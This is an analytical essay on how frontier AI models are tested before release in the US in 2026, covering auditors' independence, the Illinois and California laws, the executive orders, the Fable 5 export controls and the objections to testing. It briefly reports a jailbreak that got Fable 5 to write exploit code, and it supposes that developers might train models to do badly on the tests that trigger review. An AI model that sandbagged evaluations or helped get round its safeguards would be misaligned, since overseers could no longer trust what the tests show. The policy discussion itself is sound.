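An independent laboratory cannot test an unreleased model until the developer hands it over. Someone also has to pay for the work, decide which laboratories are competent, and act if the results are bad. These arrangements largely determine how independent the testing is, but none of the polls asked about them.

Under Fathom's plan, a state or federal government would set safety goals and license private bodies called Independent Verification Organizations. These bodies, "independent from both industry and government", would write technical criteria and check whether companies met them. Companies could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would earn a seal of approval. A state could offer them legal protection as a further incentive. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early version of California's SB 813, which would have set up similar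 voluntary testing panels but stalled that year.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a later version of SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations, while AB 1405 orders a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that. These audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so they do not necessarily test a model. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

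Other states have been more tentative. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom, and Virginia's *Chapter 426* directed a state commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026.

A weakness of Fathom's plan is that verifiers could compete by being easier to satisfy, as well as by being faster or more skilled. A company would prefer a verifier that was likely to pass its models, so the government would have to catch lenient verifiers and withdraw their licences. This would require some of the technical expertise that Fathom believes the government lacks, although checking a sample of the verifiers' work is easier than testing every model. The power to withdraw licences would also give politicians some influence over the testers.

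### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. From 2028, the Act requires some AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This rule covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York contain no such requirement.

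The auditor does not have to test any models. Each developer must publish a safety plan that includes how it identifies and responds to dangerous abilities. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the plan and met the act's other requirements on safety plans and disclosure. A company that followed a weak plan could therefore get a good report, and one that released a dangerous model in February might not be audited until December. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its own risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the act sets no minimum for their involvement.

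The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

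The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company the audit rule covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act does not let anyone block a release because of an auditor's findings.

The table compares these arrangements with the White House accord of September 2026, under which companies also hire their own auditors.

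| Job | Fathom's plan | Illinois act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Government sets goals and verifiers write technical criteria | Developer writes a safety plan on topics the act lists | Company sets internal standards |
| Deciding who is qualified | Government licenses verifiers | Act lists qualifications but creates no licence | Not specified |
| Choosing the tester or auditor | Company | Developer | Company |
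| Responding to a bad result | Verifier withholds the seal | Attorney general can seek penalties for violations | Company responds, overseen by a committee of its board |

### Auditors who depend on their clients

It is not clear who is qualified to do the Illinois audits. Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, raise the problem in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but have not yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluation laboratories understand the models, but they test them rather than audit compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers they would examine. Malackowski and Malackowski think the act forbids auditors from having such relationships. However, its text bars a "financial interest", so a laboratory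 that studied a developer's models without payment might still qualify.

The White House accord is even vaguer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be hired to assess them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers might mistake a favourable report on the rest for approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships in advance and have their work reviewed by outsiders. Her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from rules that favour accredited firms like it, but the gap she describes is real. The same gap existed in 2023, when O'Brien and Miller reported that companies had promised the Biden White House testing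 "carried out in part by independent experts" without saying who would audit them.

Even a qualified auditor with no other ties to a developer has a reason to please it, because the developer can hire someone else next year. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this incentive. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could switch to a more generous one. Many of the top-rated securities later collapsed. AI auditors might have even more reason to avoid upsetting a client, since only a few companies build frontier models and losing one could cost an auditor much of its income.

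One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of running the act, and it could also assign auditors to companies and pay them from a similar levy. Auditors would then depend less on developers but more on the state, and people who want independent testing hope to avoid both kinds of dependence.

Insurers could pay for the testing instead. Malackowski and Malackowski cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Insurers had to pay for the fires, so they wanted tests that found the faults. They would have a similar interest in AI models if developers were liable for the harm their models caused and bought insurance against it. Legal protection for companies that pass a test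 would weaken that interest, because limiting what a developer can be made to pay also limits what its insurer can lose from a bad test.

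## The objection that testing will slow innovation and restrict the market

People who oppose pre-release testing on economic grounds want developers to release models when they choose and to pay afterwards for any harm they cause. They argue that delay deprives users of better tools and helps China, that voluntary review turns into a licensing requirement, and that fixed compliance costs protect large companies from smaller competitors. They also argue that developers of downloadable models cannot meet conditions written for closed ones. The best-known opponent is David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who thinks that safety is up to the developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

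Few people reject testing altogether. In the polls for Americans for Responsible Innovation and Demand Progress, 12 percent gave the answer closest to that view. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the Future of Life Institute found 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing, so at most 21 percent opposed it.

These small shares don't show that the objection is wrong. Respondents have little way of estimating how much harm a month's delay would do, and most of the questions mention no drawbacks. The shares also leave out people who accept part of the objection. Some of its advocates support voluntary testing and object only to the power to block a release, so they would not choose "no testing" in a poll.

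### The postponed signing of May 2026

The objection succeeded most clearly on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of his order on testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), recounts that the White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies the day before and cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying to Washington.

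Officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and at first he indicated that he could accept it. He began raising concerns late on Wednesday 20 May and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which draws on the Washington Post and Politico. Politico reported that he feared voluntary vetting would work like a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

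Accounts differ on who else persuaded Trump. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also made last-minute calls. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* also reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's report false and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order. He and Meta both said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided not to sign, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

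Semafor's sources say the industry's objections worked because they appealed to officials in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. Kevin Hassett, who directs the council, had compared AI testing to drug approval only two weeks earlier.

Trump said he delayed the order because it "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. An Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation". Attendance reportedly mattered too. Politico, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), said that Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had all indicated they could not come. The reports agree that Sacks opposed the order, but the roles of Musk and Zuckerberg remain in dispute.

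The draft order's 90-day review was already voluntary, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls it mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a clause from the leaked text that rules out any licensing requirement, in the same words as the order Trump signed in June. Some companies had wanted the government to have only 14 days with a model. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured 30 days, limited the scheme to advanced models, and kept it voluntary when others in the administration wanted it mandatory.

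### Where the developers stand

The industry was divided over the May draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured it, Kahn reports. On the day Trump signed the June order, however, OpenAI released a paper asking for civilian agencies, particularly CAISI, to oversee the safety of frontier models instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

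Anthropic wants review to be mandatory. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, under rules to prevent political favouritism. Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, though private organisations authorised by the government could also do the testing.

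*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation that again includes testing and auditing. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei wants the legislation to bind every developer and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes other leading developers moving in the same direction. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards before making models that cross each new threshold of intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact on human control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said there was "no path forward without regulation".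 Neither Hassabis's endorsement nor Suleyman's statement commits a company to government testing. Musk's position is unclear, because he reportedly took part in the May lobbying but backed the direction of an earlier Amodei essay in September.

### Delay and competition with China

Testing a model before release delays its benefits. While officials examine a new model, a hospital that could use it to find flaws in its software has to use an older one. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the review, concede that organisations outside the group of trusted partners may be less prepared for new attacks in the meantime.

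Delay also weakens competition between developers. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, credits rapid progress partly to the "constant leapfrogging" between companies' models. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expects investors to value AI companies less if the government can hold back their most valuable products. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported both views after the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Sacks warned the same week that America was departing "at our peril" from its pro-innovation strategy for beating China.

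A shortage of evaluators could make the delays longer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing six models at any one time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, while another think tank, the Institute for Progress, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan assigns it. If models arrived faster than CAISI could test them, the queue would grow unless the government let some through untested.

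The restrictions of summer 2026 give some idea of how long delays last. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small vetted group on 26 June, as Techopedia reports, and to the public on 9 July. CAISI tested the model between those dates, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). VandeHei and Allen write that Anthropic recently chose to delay the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

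| Delay or time limit | Days |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited to public release | 13 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 |
| Maximum government access under the June order | 30 |
| Anthropic's own delay in training its next model | about 42 |
| Maximum government access under the May draft | 90 |

The government delayed releases, but for less time than Anthropic chose to wait on its own. The two cases are poor evidence about routine testing, because Fable 5 was already on the market and both restrictions came before the White House finished its testing framework in August. That framework is secret, so outsiders cannot easily learn how long its reviews take. CAISI's earlier evaluations suggest that testing need not delay a release, because its agreements with developers gave it no power to hold a model back.

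It also matters whether delays add up. If every model reaches the public 30 days late but the developer keeps training its successor in the meantime, the public is always 30 days behind, but progress is as fast as before. If each delay also postpones the start of work on the next model, the public is 120 days behind after four generations. Testing before release resembles the first case, because developers can keep using a model internally while evaluators examine it, though it could still slow research somewhat by postponing revenue. Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using a model to help build its successor is closer to the second case, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

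Development does not appear to have slowed since the summer. A group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. But this is one company, and it might have moved even faster without the restrictions.

The evidence that delay helps China is mixed. Axios reported that use of Chinese models surged in the same weeks as the American restrictions on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It linked the surge to customers trying to cut costs, which they would have wanted to do anyway. Two security evaluations found that Chinese models had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. This strengthens the objection to blocking American models, because an attacker who cannot get one can use a Chinese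 model instead. It weakens the case for testing less, because once the government has used an American model to find and fix a flaw, attackers cannot exploit that flaw with a Chinese one.

Chinese developers also face government checks, though these may do little to slow a Chinese model that people abroad can download. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, explains that since 2023 China has required public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch.

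### How voluntary review could become a licence

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) presents the Chinese system as a warning about what voluntary review could become. By his account, it began in 2022 as a light requirement to register algorithms. Registration became a licence when regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. He expects any American agency that can hold up a developer's revenue to use that power to extract concessions, and later administrations to demand more. His objection is to the power to block a release, since he approves of CAISI's voluntary tests and wants the government to rely on them.

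The Chinese comparison has an obvious weakness, because registration in China was compulsory from the start. An American company can leave a voluntary review, at least in law, and can challenge the government in court if officials punish it for leaving.

The best evidence for this argument nevertheless came from events in June. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman later that month to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how OpenAI limited the launch to around 20 government-approved organisations. The White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved the wider release. Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary".

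These events show that an administration can control releases without a licensing law, but they don't show that the testing order led to the controls. The government's power over Anthropic came from export law, and it would have had that power without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that abandoning the order would leave officials to set terms case by case through back channels. Trump signed it a week later, and officials still acted case by case, though the framework that might have restrained them was two months from completion.

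Clearer testing rules might have prevented the export controls. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but the government and the industry had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. A source told Axios that an agreed standard might have avoided the controls.

By late June, executives at frontier AI companies were calling the administration's improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, and they wanted a formal framework, according to a Politico report described in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

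Fixed rules also have a drawback. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that developers could try to "game" the benchmarks, for instance by training a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a review. Officials with some discretion could respond to this, but discretion makes investors nervous.

Altman's comments show how hard it is to judge the process from what companies say about it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a June memo in which he told employees that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". The day after OpenAI announced the public launch, he called the process "very productive". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI made "many changes" after talks with the administration, so the review may have improved the model. But companies also have a reason to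 praise officials whose goodwill they need for their next release.

### Fixed costs and "regulatory capture"

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. If a developer must spend $5 million on lawyers, documents and an outside audit, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25 percent for a startup with $20 million. Some startups would decide not to build a model, and the large company would face fewer competitors.

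Sacks made this argument against Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use. He objected in particular to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models need, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If the computing to train a leading model cost $1 billion, a model at the threshold would cost about $10 million, which many startups can raise. The number of companies above a fixed threshold would also grow as computing became cheaper.

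This objection is mainly about which companies the rules should cover. In October Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Illinois already limits its annual audit to developers with high revenue. But a revenue limit would exempt a small company that makes a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those people can download and modify.

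Who pays for the tests matters as much. When CAISI examines a model, taxpayers cover most of the cost and the developer mainly gives up staff time. The objection is therefore stronger against audits that companies must buy themselves than against government testing.

The charge of regulatory capture also concerns motives. Karpf (2026), who thinks a commercial race is dangerous, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If rules made it harder to catch up, the leader would gain most. The reported split over the May draft fits this explanation fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and Meta and xAI were trying to catch up. But Amodei's rules would also bind Anthropic, and the government could use its blocking power against the company, as the export controls had shown a few months earlier. A self-interested company can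 propose a good rule, so the details of the threshold and the test are a better guide to the rule's merit than its proposer's motives.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Such models are often cheaper to use. Researchers can study them closely, and companies can adapt them to their own work without sending data to the developer.

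The conditions that the government accepted for closed models in 2026 would not work for open-weight models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after retraining a classifier, a separate program that watches for dangerous requests, and CAISI confirmed that the classifier blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of attempts. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own computers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. OpenAI could begin with 20 approved customers and widen access later, but an open-weight developer that gave its weights to 20 organisations would have to trust all of them not to share the files.

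A required review that insisted on such controls would effectively ban American companies from releasing powerful open-weight models, but Americans could still download Chinese ones. Anthropic said during the June dispute that researchers could get the behaviour that worried the government from other American models and from Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The objection is that a strict rule would drive users to foreign models that no American official had tested and leave the public little safer.

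Supporters of testing could reply that the lack of these controls is what makes some open-weight models dangerous. They could also design the review to measure what an open-weight model can do without safeguards. If it cannot give serious help with an attack, the developer needs no classifier and can publish it. Most open-weight models would probably pass. The hard cases are the few that would fail, where the choice is between giving up the benefits of an open model and accepting a risk that nobody can later undo, though testing can at least show how large that risk is.

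### Liability after harm

Many opponents of required review still want developers to be held responsible for the damage their models cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down, but should stop demanding an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Under product liability, people harmed by a defective product can sue the company that made it. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to test them thoroughly and not to release a harmful one.

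This has advantages over asking permission. Developers can release a safe model without waiting for an official's approval, and they pay no damages if they cause no harm. It also leaves the release decision with the people who know most about the model. Amodei acknowledges the concern, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He gives this as one reason Anthropic earlier preferred laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures.

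Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so it is worth the money to society. But if the developer has only $2 billion to lose, the precaution saves it an expected $2 million, and it would be better off skipping it. Compulsory insurance would help only if it covered close to the full possible damage. Small companies, which the fixed-cost argument is meant to protect, have the least to lose and so the weakest incentive to take precautions.

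Victims may also struggle to prove their case. After a cyberattack, investigators would have to work out which model the attackers used and whether the attack would have been possible without it. A company whose network has failed may never learn which model was used to write the code, whereas a patient harmed by a drug can usually name the drug. The developer could also argue that the criminals were to blame.

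A country can have both testing and liability, though opponents of testing sometimes present liability as a replacement for it. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to do safety testing. Testing would replace liability, as Sacks fears, if passing a test made a developer immune from lawsuits. A law could instead let courts consider the test result as evidence and leave the developer liable for harm that the evaluators missed.

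## The objection that testing gives the state too much control or enables surveillance

People who make this objection have four main fears: that officials could block or favour models for political reasons, that they could decide which customers may use a powerful model, that security agencies could use an unreleased model in their own operations, and that the government could read people's conversations with chatbots. A safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. For example, moving the tests from the NSA to a civilian office would make security agencies less likely to use a model before its release, but civilian officials could still block or favour models for political reasons.

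Not all groups that defend civil liberties or free markets oppose testing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the June order's testing and benchmarking programmes "important to promote cybersecurity" and welcomed its attempt to avoid mandatory licensing, as quoted in McCarter & English's *June EO a ‘Continuation of White House Approach to AI,’ Lawyer Says* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but criticised its unclear criteria and the government's role in decisions, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

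The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, objects more strongly. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee on the EFF's behalf that companies should be able to release models without permission. He called limits on releases "neither appropriate nor necessary" and wanted the government to secure its own computer systems instead. The EFF would therefore reject a government power to block releases even under a carefully written law, though its argument does not rule out voluntary tests.

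### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a directive under export law that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

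Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including some of its own weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

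OpenAI's case began with a request from two White House offices, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the model to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It did not want such limits to become the "long-term default", because they kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release.

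| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Binding directive under export law | Request |
| Status of the model | Released three days earlier | Not yet released |
| Reported concern | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability like that of Mythos |
| Who had access at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 companies |

The testing framework was still unfinished, so the two cases are better evidence of how this administration uses its power over AI companies than of how the framework works.

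### Blocking or favouring models for political reasons

Neither the CAISI agreements nor the June order includes the power to block a release, so an official with a political motive would have to use another law, as Lutnick did, or count on the company's reluctance to offend the government, which may be enough. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections once the 30 days are up, but that developers know they could face "legal and financial backlash".

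Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. When another department took Anthropic's best models off the market a few months later, some observers suspected retaliation.

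Some of the evidence fits that suspicion. On 12 June officials acted against Anthropic alone, although Anthropic says competitors' models could do the same thing. The officials did not explain the danger in writing. But the warning came from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and has no obvious reason to harm it. Two weeks later the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel. The administration's allies deny any link to the Pentagon dispute. Without detailed reasons from the government, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspicion is correct, and any officials who acted in good faith cannot easily prove it.

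Political favour could also help a company. The Brennan Center points out that AI developers can appeal directly to Trump, and that some made large donations to him or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

Political pressure can reach the evaluators too. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about turnover at CAISI. The administration had removed CAISI's head, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, which many people attributed to hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A director who expects to last only a few months is poorly placed to resist a cabinet official who dislikes a test result.

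Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Observers had expected to see the testing framework, because the order classified only the benchmarks and the threshold. But a White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute still published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

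Publishing results would make favouritism harder, because an official who blocked one model and cleared another with the same score would have to explain the difference. Publication has support in both parties. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI's experts publish their research where possible. But if the government published everything, attackers would learn which of their methods it can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that reason for classifying the benchmark, but objects that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. CAISI could publish its methods and overall results, and auditors with security clearances could examine the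 rest.

Openness would not stop an official determined to block a model. A statute with set grounds for refusal and a right of appeal could constrain such an official more, especially if it also required written reasons and set a deadline for decisions. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it received the directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process". The Brennan Center suggests that Congress create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. The EFF would object to licensing even by an independent authority.

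### Deciding who gets access

The government can influence who gets a model first, even if it allows the release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers for GPT-5.6 and the government gave feedback. Sam Altman reportedly told his staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". A White House official later told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

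The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have refused, but the request still changed the launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected that it might need to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described the result to Roytburg and Nolan as an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

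The June order makes this sort of influence a regular part of the process, because developers can work with the government to choose trusted partners. The status is valuable because a bank that gets a model early can find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have anything as good, while its competitor has to wait. The public and many of the companies that might want to be chosen don't know how the government and developers choose these partners. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the framework, while smaller AI labs were unhappy that it would stay private.

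Without the government, however, the developer would decide alone who gets access. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic picked the first users of Mythos in April and that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by June. A small hospital that Anthropic left out had no right of appeal either. The government may also know better which companies have foreign ties or poor security. It also has a reason to include organisations that matter little commercially, because the June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

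*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that giving some users access before others is less of a problem than the lack of accountability. It asks who sets the access tiers, "on what published criteria", and what an excluded organisation can do about it. The simplest safeguard would be to publish those criteria and give rejected applicants a reason and a quick appeal. The restrictions should also expire unless an official renews them in writing. OpenAI's limited release lasted only 13 days, but nothing in its published terms required it to end then.

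Foreign users have the least protection. The June directive affected people in allied countries as much as people in China, and an American appeals process might not cover them. RUSI expects the episode to encourage other countries to build their own models or use open ones, including Chinese ones.

### Early use by security agencies

Under the June order, the NSA could get a powerful hacking tool up to 30 days before any trusted partner. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards. If the NSA received such a version, the tool would rarely refuse an instruction.

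It is unclear from the published documents whether the NSA may use such a tool in its own operations. The order calls for "use" requirements, along with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, but leaves the agencies to write them. They may have done so in the unpublished August framework. It is also unclear whether the NSA gets models with weakened safeguards, since NIST describes that practice only under CAISI's agreements.

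Guariglia worries that agencies will find flaws and keep them secret. He gives the example of EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software. The NSA left the flaw open to use it for surveillance. Others obtained the tool, and attackers used it in 2017 to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Guariglia argues that AI strengthens the case for disclosure because it makes flaws easier to find, so someone else is more likely to find the same one.

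The order partly addresses this concern. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. But companies don't have to join, and the order doesn't require agencies to report every flaw they find while testing a model.

The Pentagon dispute suggests another risk. Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models by contract, but those limits might not apply to a model that an agency received for testing under a different agreement, unless that agreement repeated them. There is no public evidence that an agency has used testing to get around such limits. An agency would also have less reason to do so if it could get the model by other means, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) lists the US government among the first users of Mythos 5. In that case, testing would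 mainly give the agency the model a few weeks earlier, and perhaps without safeguards.

A testing agreement could forbid any use except evaluation and require agencies to report flaws to the software's maker within a fixed time. The developer could keep the model on its own computers and cut off access when the test ends, though some classified tests may have to run on government machines. The White House planned access logs to protect against theft, and an inspector from outside the agency could also check them for misuse.

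### Reading users' conversations

Testing an unreleased model does not require access to users' conversations, because the public has not yet used it. Evaluators write their own questions or run a standard set, then record the model's answers. They need a copy of the model or a connection to it, but not the developer's customer records. Neither the June order nor NIST's announcement of the May agreements contains anything about giving evaluators user data.

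Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order also contains few privacy protections. Hickok adds that the government gets early access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people. A model can sometimes repeat fragments of its training text, which may include users' chats if the developer trained on them. But an evaluator couldn't reliably look up a particular person's conversations this way, and anyone could try the same thing once the model was released.

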